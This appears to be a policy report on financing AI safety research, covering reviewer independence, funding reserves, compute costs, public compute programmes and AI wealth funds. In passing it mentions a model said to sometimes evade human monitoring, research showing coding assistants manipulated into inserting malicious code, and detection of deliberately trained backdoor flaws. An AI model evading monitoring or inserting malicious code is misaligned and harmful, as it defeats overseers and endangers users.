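Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. According to Transformer, the policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, said that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" to such reviewers. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient's predecessor and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

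A reviewer that depends on those donations has a reason not to anger people who own Anthropic stock, even though it owns none itself. This pressure doesn't require threats, because donors tend to support groups they agree with, and those groups can then hire more people and publish more. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, expects groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible to do well. It thinks groups like PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, will probably get little.

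Organisations have adopted very different rules:

| Organisation | Takes money from AI companies? | Takes money from their staff? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models | No | Not from executives or people it works with on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Not stated |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | No | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No | No |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Not stated | No published policy |

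METR's written rule would still allow donations from most employees of AI companies. METR told Transformer that it is usually much stricter in practice and has turned down money to protect its impartiality. Outsiders could check the stricter rule more easily if METR wrote it down.

Epoch AI accepts money from companies whose models it compares. This need not bias its results, but readers have to trust that it would publish one that embarrassed a funder. The $68 million from Coefficient should make it easier for Epoch to manage without a company's support.

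Redwood was in a stronger position when OpenAI asked it to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in, because its $36 million grant from Coefficient meant it did not need OpenAI's money to stay open. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI still chose the investigators, though, and a future company could invite friendlier ones. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic might also have led OpenAI to question Redwood's neutrality.

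Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone does not prove this, because Coefficient turns down many groups for other reasons. Stronger evidence would be a pattern across many grants in which groups that want binding limits are passed over for others whose work is no better. Some money does reach people who want to restrict AI. Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, off-switches and committees that could veto AI projects.

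Berger rejected the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", saying it is "definitely not" and has less of a personal stake in the companies' rivalry. In October 2026 Coefficient went further and said that it and Good Ventures would by default give away all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

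This is a good rule, because a charity that buys bednets has no say over which AI critics get funding. But the rule doesn't address friendships and shared beliefs. Someone who has given away their shares can still reject a critic of Anthropic for honest reasons they learned from colleagues there.

A complete ban on donations from AI staff would be safer for testers, but it could leave them short of money if those staff become the field's main donors. As a compromise, employees could sell their shares and put the cash into a pooled fund, with people who have no ties to the companies choosing the grants. Testers would then never have to ask a particular employee for money.

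The people running a fund for safety research have to stay independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023 and had an outside body, the Meridian Institute, run it. Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

The research group FAR.AI lists this fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), along with Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having several funders makes it less exposed to industry pressure than a group with only one would be.

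### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has already had one sudden stop, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. The fund had started making grants only that year, with money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Some recipients never got the grants it had promised, and some had to give money back.

Suppose the fund had promised a group $3 million over three years and paid the first $1 million, of which the group had spent $800,000. The group loses the remaining $2 million in the collapse. If the bankrupt company's administrators then reclaim the first payment for its creditors, the group owes $1 million and has only $200,000 of it left. The group is then in debt, which doesn't normally happen when a grant ends.

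Money from AI shares should be less exposed to this danger. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic stock even if the AI industry collapsed. A fall in the share price would only reduce future gifts. Recipients would still be at risk if a donor turned out to have committed fraud, so they should ask where a very large gift comes from.

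Losing Coefficient, which helped some of the Future Fund's recipients, would be much harder to absorb than losing the Future Fund was. The next largest funder on Manifund's list expects to give a quarter as much as Coefficient, and its giving depends on OpenAI's value.

### A reserve for a 50-person group

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are also heavily exposed to AI. A 10 per cent chance of losing most of its income is enough to make a group plan for the loss.

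Eighteen months is a sensible period to plan for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. If the next round kept the same timetable, a group that lost its funding just after the April deadline could wait about 17 months for its results. Faster grants exist, but most are too small for a large organisation.

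A hypothetical group has 50 staff, who cost an average of $200,000 a year each, including taxes and benefits. It spends $15 million a year: $10 million on staff, $3 million on computing power and $2 million on rent and everything else. Its main funder supplies 60 per cent of the total, and the other $6 million comes from elsewhere.

If the main funder stops giving, the group could keep all its staff or give 15 people three months' notice. If it gives notice, it would also halve its spending on computing power after those three months, but would still have to pay the rent.

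| | Keep all 50 staff | Cut to 35 after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Spending over 18 months | $22.5 million | $16.9 million |
| Income from other funders | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Reserve needed | $13.5 million | $7.9 million |
| Reserve needed if the other funders halve their grants | $18.0 million | $12.4 million |

The last row matters because a fall in AI shares could hurt several funders at once. For a group that keeps all its staff and its other funders, there is a simple rule:

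months of spending to hold in reserve = months to survive × main funder's share of the budget

A group that gets 60 per cent of its money from one funder would need 18 × 0.6, or 10.8 months. At 90 per cent it would need 16.2 months, and at 30 per cent it would need 5.4.

Few groups could save this much from their ordinary grants. If the example group put aside 10 per cent of its budget each year, it would need nine years to save $13.5 million. A donor could instead fund the whole reserve at once. The group should keep the money in cash or short-term government bonds, because if it held AI shares and they fell by 60 per cent, the reserve would last just over seven months instead of 18.

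Replacing Coefficient's grants across the whole field for 18 months would cost roughly $1.5 billion at its 2026 rate of giving, assuming the groups it funds did not cut their spending. That is about 1 per cent of the value of the Anthropic stock set aside or promised for public purposes, even without counting the founders' pledges. A shared reserve would not be much cheaper than separate ones, because most of the groups would need it at the same time.

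Money held in reserve can't pay for research now, and it can let a group keep a failing project alive. A donor who worries about this could leave the money with an independent trustee, who would release it only if the main funder stopped paying.

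## Paying for access to computing power

The hypothetical 50-person group spends a fifth of its budget on computing power. Safety researchers need it because they learn the most about a model by running it, often many thousands of times. They have to load a model onto chips and record its internal calculations to see what happens inside it. Testing whether a training method makes models safer also requires training a model with that method.

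The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and study it on rented chips. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. However much computing power outsiders have, they can usually only send these models questions and read the answers, unless the company agrees to give them more access.

### What an experiment costs

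AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and suppliers charge by the GPU-hour, or one chip for one hour. Price comparisons usually use Nvidia's H100. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide on a GPU rental company's website, puts the price at about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39. A later update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid price in October as $5.97.

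Suppose a team wants to know whether it can detect a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. It first has to make such a model, which takes 64 H100s two weeks:

64 chips × 24 hours × 14 days = 21,504 GPU-hours

One training run costs about $73,000 at the median price and $128,000 at Amazon's. A convincing test needs several models with different flaws and several with none. Ten training runs would cost between $729,000 and $1.28 million, excluding the cost of searching the models for flaws.

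Prices can also rise in the middle of a project. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the first price, $1 million bought about 588,000 hours, and at the second, about 426,000. Suppliers had also run out of chips to rent without a long contract, so some groups could not rent them even though they had the money.

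### Four ways to supply it

A donor can give a group cash to rent chips, persuade an AI company to give it credits, support a public facility, or buy the group its own chips.

| Channel | Who can refuse access | What happens when rental prices fall | Bills left if funding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to rent chips | A supplier with no spare capacity | Cash buys more hours, except under a fixed contract | The rest of any contract |
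| Credits from an AI company | The company | Recipients gain only if the company cuts its own prices | None, but the work may stop |
| Shared public facility | The body that allocates time, or the government | Little changes for users, who pay nothing | None for users, but the operator still has staff and power to pay for |
| Chips the group owns | Nobody, though they cannot run closed models | The chips lose resale value | Power, space, staff and any loan |

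Buying chips may cost less than renting them for a group that uses them constantly. An H100 sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). At $30,000, it costs as much as renting one at the median price for 8,850 hours, or about a year of continuous use. But the buyer also needs servers, electricity, cooling and technicians, and a group that uses the chip half the time needs twice as long to recover its price. Despite these extra costs, some Californian colleges are setting up their own data centres while continuing to work with commercial providers, according to Echelman's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

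Renting computing power offers some protection if AI shares fall. If a donor's stock loses 60 per cent of its value, a $10 million computing grant might shrink to $4 million. If rental prices halve at the same time, the $4 million would still buy 80 per cent of the hours that the $10 million would have bought. Prices may not fall that far, but they are likely to fall if AI companies need fewer chips.

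### Company credits as tied aid

Foreign aid has long had an equivalent of company credits in tied aid, which must be spent with the donor, usually by buying from companies in the donor's country. Catrinus Jepma's *The Tying of Aid* (1991), published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that tying raised the cost of goods and services by 15 to 30 per cent. At those rates, $1 billion of tied aid buys what $770 million to $870 million of cash would. Another OECD study, *The Development Effectiveness of Food Aid* (2006), found that food shipped from donor countries cost about 50 per cent more than food bought locally.

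Recipients of tied aid can't look for a cheaper supplier, and donors have a reason to favour projects that need what their own companies sell. Credits from an AI company can create both problems.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI pledged $1 billion of subsidised access to Daybreak, its AI tools for defending computer systems. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the sum as credit for OpenAI's own products, so a water company can't use it to hire an engineer or buy a competitor's tool.

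The value of the pledge depends on what recipients would otherwise have paid. A week later, OpenAI offered American governments 50 per cent off usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). If that discount covers Daybreak, a city that receives credits worth $100 at full price saves only $50. A small utility that would never have bought the tools saves nothing, although it may still become safer. The pledge probably also costs OpenAI well below $1 billion, because software list prices normally include a margin over the cost of computing power.

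OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits within six months, which works out to about $167 million a month. An equal split of the total among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces it had already approved for Daybreak would give each $500,000. Many of the intended recipients have few security staff to check and fix the flaws that the tools find. OpenAI has arranged training and technical help, including a pilot with a group that shares security information among state and local bodies. It expects AI-enabled attacks to spread within months, which is a good reason to move quickly. But a utility that reorganises its security around Daybreak could have to pay full price in March 2027.

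Tied aid can still be worth having if the donor would otherwise give nothing. OpenAI would probably not have given water companies $1 billion in cash, and few other suppliers could offer tools as capable. OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in. On the day of the pledge, it released a model that it said could at times try to evade human monitoring.

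Credits for safety research raise a harder problem, because the donor may also be the subject of the research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers free credits to use their models. These credits let researchers send questions to a model, which is enough for many tests of its behaviour but not for examining its internal calculations. A group that relies on them also needs the company's continued approval, and a tester who provokes a model into dangerous behaviour may break the terms of use.

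Separating access from payment would be safer. A company could open its models to any researcher an outside body approves, and promise not to withdraw access because of unwelcome results. Donors would pay for the usage. To fund computing power alone, they could copy Britain's *Cloud access call* scheme, which offers small firms up to £400,000 of credits to spend with one or more approved suppliers.

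### Public facilities in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free access to chips, models and data from public bodies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire after two years, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years.

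Some of this work is directly relevant to safety. In *NAIRR at 2 years*, the National Science Foundation, which leads the programme, describes a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the internal calculations of large language models. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code.

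*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the chips at each federally supported site. Five sites together have 1,360 H100s or closely related chips, and there are many older chips. NAIRR's users have to share these machines with other researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the initial pilot had the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, but most of that capacity was not available all year.

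Applicants send a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants hear within three months, and those who succeed have a year to use their computing time and must publish their results. The programme's priorities include interpretability, security and trust, so safety research fits it well.

Every supplier has a representative on the matching committee. A researcher who wants to test OpenAI's models might prefer OpenAI not to see the plan. Applicants can hide their proposals from the private partners if they ask only for government machines, but they then give up the companies' contributions. Those contributions can also stop, and in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

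Most of the new public money will not buy chips. The National Science Foundation is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. The centre will coordinate suppliers, train users and build a single website for them. NSF has also announced $100 million for regional AI hubs, but according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants, the hubs' own members have to pay for the computing. A donor could buy chips for a hub that already has money for staff, and let reviewers choose the users.

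CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no chips. A 2025 state law called for a plan for the cluster, but that part of the law takes effect only once the state provides money, according to CounselStack, a legal database. The state left CalCompute out of the 2026 budget. Volunteers then formed a consortium with the state's approval, and its report is due by 1 January 2027, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

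CalCompute could still become useful for safety. In November 2026 a state agency recommended that it give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced models, funded by a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verifiers. If those fees came to $100 million a year, a 5 per cent surcharge would raise $5 million, enough to rent about 1.5 million H100-hours. That is a modest amount, but the funding would not depend on the price of AI shares, and the developers would not choose who used the computing power. The law would also let the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute if the cluster were established at the university.

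### The British AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with an H100-generation GPU, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is four times as many chips as the five American sites have together. The government is also spending £36 million on a new machine that will increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

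The government wants AIRR to have at least 20 times its early-2025 capacity by 2030. *Expression of Interest* (2026), from DSIT, then the ministry responsible for science, sets out plans for a £750 million machine, with £400 million for newer types of chip designed to run models and £350 million for established hardware, the data centre and related costs. The first part should open in early 2028 and the full service in 2029–30. A research organisation will host the machine, but the ministry will decide who may use it.

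Applicants in the latest round could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. The flaw-detection team's ten training runs would need about 215,000. The round offered 8 million GPU-hours in total, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. At the median H100 price, those hours were worth about $27 million, roughly half a per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter bill for short-term capacity.

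The *AI open access call* describes an unusual way of choosing projects, in which applicants review up to five of one another's proposals and officials sort the results into three tiers. Projects in the top tier get computing time first. A partial lottery helps decide between similar projects, which makes it harder for one reviewer's preferences to shape the whole field. But the round's six priorities were mainly scientific, such as fusion energy and medical research, and none was AI safety. The government can also pause a project's access to make room for urgent national work.

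Public facilities protect researchers from the companies they study, but not from changes in government priorities. A safety group that relied entirely on AIRR would have no computing power if the next round excluded its work, so it would be wise to keep some cash to rent its own.

### Borrowing for data centres

Companies that supply computing power borrow much as governments did in the 1970s. A data-centre company borrows to buy chips, rents them to an AI developer under a long contract and uses the rent to repay the loan. The loan payments are fixed, but the rent depends on the developer staying in business. Many borrowers also rely on the same few developers, as many governments in the 1970s relied on the same export markets.

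Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that a group of investors agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion, and that Aligned was considering borrowing as much as $50 billion to expand. A $50 billion debt would be more than half of what Mexico owed in 1982, before adjusting for inflation. Like loan repayments, Anthropic's $895.4 billion of computing commitments fall due whether or not its revenue grows.

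Nvidia is one of the investors buying Aligned, and it backed a $20 billion fundraising round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both companies need the kind of chips that Nvidia sells, so these investments resemble supplier finance, in which a seller helps its customers pay. If a chipmaker lends a customer $100 million to buy its chips, it records $100 million of sales. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses the unpaid part of the loan and a future buyer. Investing in the customer's shares carries much of the same risk, except that the customer owes no interest and can't default on the investment.

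Oil money is involved again. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, also invested in Aligned and has backed OpenAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala took over a large Anthropic stake that had belonged to FTX. Unlike the depositors of the 1970s, these funds bear any losses themselves, but a fall in the value of the shares they hold doesn't force an AI company to default.

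The rise in H100 rents gives some reason for optimism about the debt. The chip went on sale in 2022, so a lender might reasonably expect today's chips to earn money for years. But the gap between the rental prices of Nvidia's B200 and its older H200 widened from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 in 2026, which the investor Tunguz reads as a sign that older chips are losing value.

Both can be right, because a shortage can push up the rent on every chip even as older chips fall further behind new ones. The lender's safety then depends on the shortage lasting as long as the loan. Even without a market crash, a large supply of better chips could cut the rent on old ones. Data centres can also be destroyed. Iran has bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Phenomenal World.

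### A $100 million loan for chips

A safety organisation could take on the same risk. Suppose a hypothetical research body borrows $100 million for chips over five years at a fixed 9 per cent and repays it in equal monthly instalments. With a monthly interest rate *m* of 0.75 per cent:

monthly payment = $100 million × *m* ÷ (1 − (1 + *m*)⁻⁶⁰) = $2.08 million

That is $24.9 million a year. The table assumes the chips lose 29.3 per cent of their remaining value each year, so they are worth half their original price after two years.

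| End of year | Still owed | Value of the chips | Left after selling the chips and repaying the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83.4 million | $70.7 million | −$12.7 million |
| 2 | $65.3 million | $50.0 million | −$15.3 million |
| 3 | $45.4 million | $35.4 million | −$10.1 million |
| 4 | $23.7 million | $25.0 million | +$1.3 million |
| 5 | $0 | $17.7 million | +$17.7 million |

If its funder stops paying after two years, the body would still owe $15.3 million after selling every chip. If it keeps the chips, it has to find $24.9 million a year for three more years, plus the cost of running them. It could rent them out, but if the funder stopped paying because AI shares had fallen, rents would probably be low too.

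A loan on which the body paid only interest for the first two years, as many borrowers did in the 1970s, would be far worse. After two years the body would still owe the full $100 million, and selling the chips would leave it $50 million short. A floating rate would be a smaller danger than the falling value of the chips. If the rate on the original loan rose to 13 per cent after two years, the yearly payments would increase from $24.9 million to $26.4 million.

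The lender would bear the loss if the body had no other assets and went bankrupt. A lender who expected that would probably ask a donor to guarantee the loan. The donor might then have to pay just after its own wealth had fallen. If it had set aside $65 million of AI stock for the guarantee and the stock lost 60 per cent, it would have $26 million left for the guarantee.

A donor could reduce the risk by paying part of the price. If the donor paid $25 million and the body borrowed the other $75 million, the body would owe $49 million after two years, slightly less than the chips were worth. If the donor paid the full $100 million, the body would owe nothing. It could then sell the chips for $50 million if its funding ended, and use the money to pay its staff while it looked for another funder.

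## Putting the money into public funds

Most outside money for safety research comes from donors and companies that can stop giving. A government could instead collect part of the AI windfall and put it in a public fund, as several oil producers have done with their oil money. It would have to collect the money, protect it, decide how much to spend each year and choose who spends it. If it gets any of these steps wrong, even a very large fund could do nothing for AI safety.

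### Taxing companies that make losses

Governments usually tax a company's profits, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have none. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that they pay no US federal corporate income tax as a result. The companies that sell chips and computing power do make profits, but they get large tax breaks, which totalled $75 billion in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

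AI could also shrink the tax revenue that governments already rely on. About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on work, a figure that Ramzanali takes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. In their research, they suggest taxing consumption more if AI displaces workers, and eventually taxing AI systems directly.

In August 2026 three members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, proposed a tax that companies would owe even if they made no profit. A large AI company would pay the greater of 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5 per cent.

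A 3 per cent tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have cost it $510 million and raised its operating loss from $567 million to almost $1.1 billion. If the tax covered everything they sell, Anthropic and OpenAI would together pay about $3.5 billion a year at their recent rates of revenue. Income from the tax would not depend on share prices, but customers would probably bear some of the cost.

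The rising rate suits the bill's purpose of paying for jobs in building, infrastructure and care when people lose work. It suits safety research less well, because an AI system can be dangerous even when unemployment is low.

### Taking shares instead of cash

A company that has no cash to spare can still issue new shares and hand them to the government. As with Anthropic's gifts of stock, its existing shareholders bear the cost. If the government is to end up with a share *s* of the company:

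new shares ÷ existing shares = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The company issues 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing shares to create a 5 per cent stake, and 100 to create a 50 per cent stake.

In July 2026, OpenAI was reported to be discussing giving the US government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Sam Altman reportedly wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion at its listing price, but the government could spend none of that until it sold shares or the company paid a dividend.

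Altman has also proposed an annual version, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, in which companies above a certain size would transfer shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If the new shares made up 2.5 per cent of the company each year and the fund never sold any, it would own 22 per cent after ten years and 40 per cent after twenty, so a government could gradually gain control of a company without deciding to.

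Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate in June 2026, would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue enough new shares to give the government a 50 per cent stake at once. They would also have to match any later share issue with an equal one for the government. The act covers data centres, chips and robotics as well as AI models, so it would probably reach well beyond the industry's leading firms, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by American Action Forum. The companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

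McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay each American $1,000 a year. Half of Anthropic at its listing price would supply only about a tenth of the $7 trillion, so the rest would have to come from many other companies.

Finding the cash would be difficult too. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, or $350 billion if the fund is worth $7 trillion, but no payment may require the fund to sell its shares. Dividends could supply the cash, but companies that make losses rarely pay them. The fund's managers could choose to sell shares, but raising $350 billion would mean selling more than four times as much stock each year as Anthropic did in its record listing.

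### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI suggested a milder version in a policy paper of 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). Its "Public Wealth Fund" would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. This mix is sensible because a fund that also invested in supermarkets and hospital suppliers would lose less if AI shares fell.

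The paper is vague about where the money would come from. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would supply part of it, but in the passage that Gardels quotes, OpenAI proposes only that policymakers and companies work out together how to start the fund. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It also offered people developing such policies research grants of up to $100,000 in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its products, and had more than 400 responses by June.

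### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise to share its profits before it has any. In *The Windfall Clause*, a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a binding contract under which an AI company would donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The amount depends on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Like an income tax, the clause applies each rate only to the profit within its bracket. These are the rates in the report's illustrative version:

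| Profit as a share of world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the report's own example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would give:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
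- 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of the profit.

At today's profits the clause would raise very little. World product is now above $110 trillion a year, so a company would have to earn more than $110 billion in a year before it owed anything. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, but it would owe only 1 per cent of the excess, or a few hundred million dollars. Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its revenue, at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, were profit. A company that earned $1.1 trillion, far more than any company has ever made, would owe $9.9 billion, or 0.9 per cent of its profit.

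O'Keefe and colleagues chose such a high threshold because a company can promise a great deal while a windfall is unlikely and the expected cost is small. The small expected cost also makes the promise easier to reconcile with American company law, which requires directors to serve the company's interests. An earlier paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues' *The Windfall Clause* (2019), argues that a campaigner has to persuade only one company at a time, whereas a tax needs a political majority. The money could also cross borders more easily than tax revenue does.

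These advantages shrink as AI companies grow. A promise that looked almost free in 2020 could look expensive to investors who have valued a company at more than $1 trillion because they expect huge profits.

No AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI introduced something similar in 2019, a cap on investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before the cap had produced any money for the public, and the nonprofit received shares instead. A clause that outsiders could enforce would be harder to drop, which is why the 2020 report would make the bodies that distribute the money parties to the contract.

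The table compares what each method would bring in from Anthropic today.

| Method | First year's yield | Can the government spend it at once? | Who could weaken it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on revenue | About $2 billion | Yes | Congress |
| 5% shareholding | About $75 billion of shares | Only by selling them | Congress, or whoever manages the shares |
| Windfall Clause | Nothing | – | The company and the body it has promised to pay |

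A revenue tax looks best for someone who wants money for safety research soon. A shareholding would bring in far more over time if the government sold enough of it before the price fell.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway taxes oil companies at a combined rate of 78 per cent, and the state owns stakes in oilfields and about two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. The government puts its net oil income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which it created in 1990 and first paid into in 1996. At the end of 2025 the fund held more than 20 trillion kroner, or roughly $2 trillion, which is around $350,000 for each person in the country.

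Norges Bank, the central bank, runs the fund under limits from the finance ministry. It invests only abroad, mostly in shares, and may not own more than 10 per cent of the voting stock in any one listed company. Investing abroad keeps the money from pushing up prices and wages at home, the danger Saudi Arabia feared in 1974. It also limits the fund's losses when the price of oil falls, since most of its money is in other industries.

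Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a rule that limits what they spend from the fund, over time, to its expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 per cent of the fund's value a year, and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. If returns match the estimate, the fund keeps its buying power indefinitely. When the fund is worth 20 trillion kroner, the rule allows 600 billion kroner a year. A government can exceed the limit in a recession and spend less in a boom, so a fall in share prices need not force cuts to services such as schools.

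Norway's fund lost about 23 per cent on its investments in 2008, but it had no lenders to repay and could keep buying shares while they were cheap. It recovered most of the loss the next year. The fund still rebalances, and the Council on Foreign Relations calls Norway the "portfolio balancer par excellence" because it recently bought bonds to keep shares from becoming too large a part of the portfolio.

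The spending rule limits only the total amount spent. Parliament decides how to use the money in its ordinary budget, so Norwegian AI safety research would have to compete with hospitals and pensions for funding.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and related income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now holds more than $80 billion. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary vote, but it can't spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution again. Since 2018 state law has limited withdrawals to about 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years.

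The state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Recent payments, according to the US Senate bill, were $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 payment included a one-off amount for energy costs, and politics explains much of the rest of the variation. In 2016, after low oil prices caused a budget shortfall, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half. Since then, the state has had to divide each year's withdrawal between the dividend and public services.

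Alaska's averaging rule would help grant recipients after a crash, but it would also drain a fund faster. Suppose a fund holds $75 billion of AI stock for several years, and the stock then falls by 60 per cent and stays there. The table simplifies each rule slightly.

| Spending rule | Yearly spending before the fall | First year after the fall | Share of the remaining fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of current value, as in Norway | $2.25 billion | $0.9 billion | 3% |
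| 5% of the average over five years, as in Alaska | $3.75 billion | $3.3 billion | 11% |
| 5% of the average over one year, as in the Sanders bill | $3.75 billion | $1.5 billion | 5% |

Under the Alaskan rule, recipients would have about four more years to adjust before their income fell by the full 60 per cent. Under the Sanders bill, a $1,000 dividend would drop to $400 almost immediately.

### How Nauru's fund ran out

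Mining phosphate for fertiliser once gave Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, one of the world's highest incomes per person. Nauru put part of the money into a trust meant to support the islanders after the phosphate ran out. By common estimates, the trust shrank from A$1.3 billion in 1991 to A$138 million in 2002.

Governments borrowed against the trust's assets to cover budget deficits and put money into poor investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. In 2004 a lender's receivers took over the trust's Australian properties.

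Nauru's fund was nominally diversified, with hotels and office blocks in several countries, but this did not protect it from ministers who used it as security for loans. A safety fund needs protection against such borrowing, because a government short of money could borrow against the fund's AI shares without formally spending any of them.

### The oil surpluses of 2003–14

Oil exporters relied less on banks the next time they had large surpluses. After 2003, China's growth helped push the price of oil from around $20 a barrel to more than $100. Saudi Arabia's surpluses from 2005 to 2015 came to more than $1 trillion, compared with $160 billion from 1974 to 1982, before adjusting for inflation.

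By then several Gulf states had sovereign wealth funds, which bought shares and stakes in private companies. Central banks also bought American government bonds, but a good deal of the money still went to banks. The dollars that central banks worldwide held on deposit rose from $260 billion at the end of 2002 to nearly $800 billion five years later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although not all of that came from oil.

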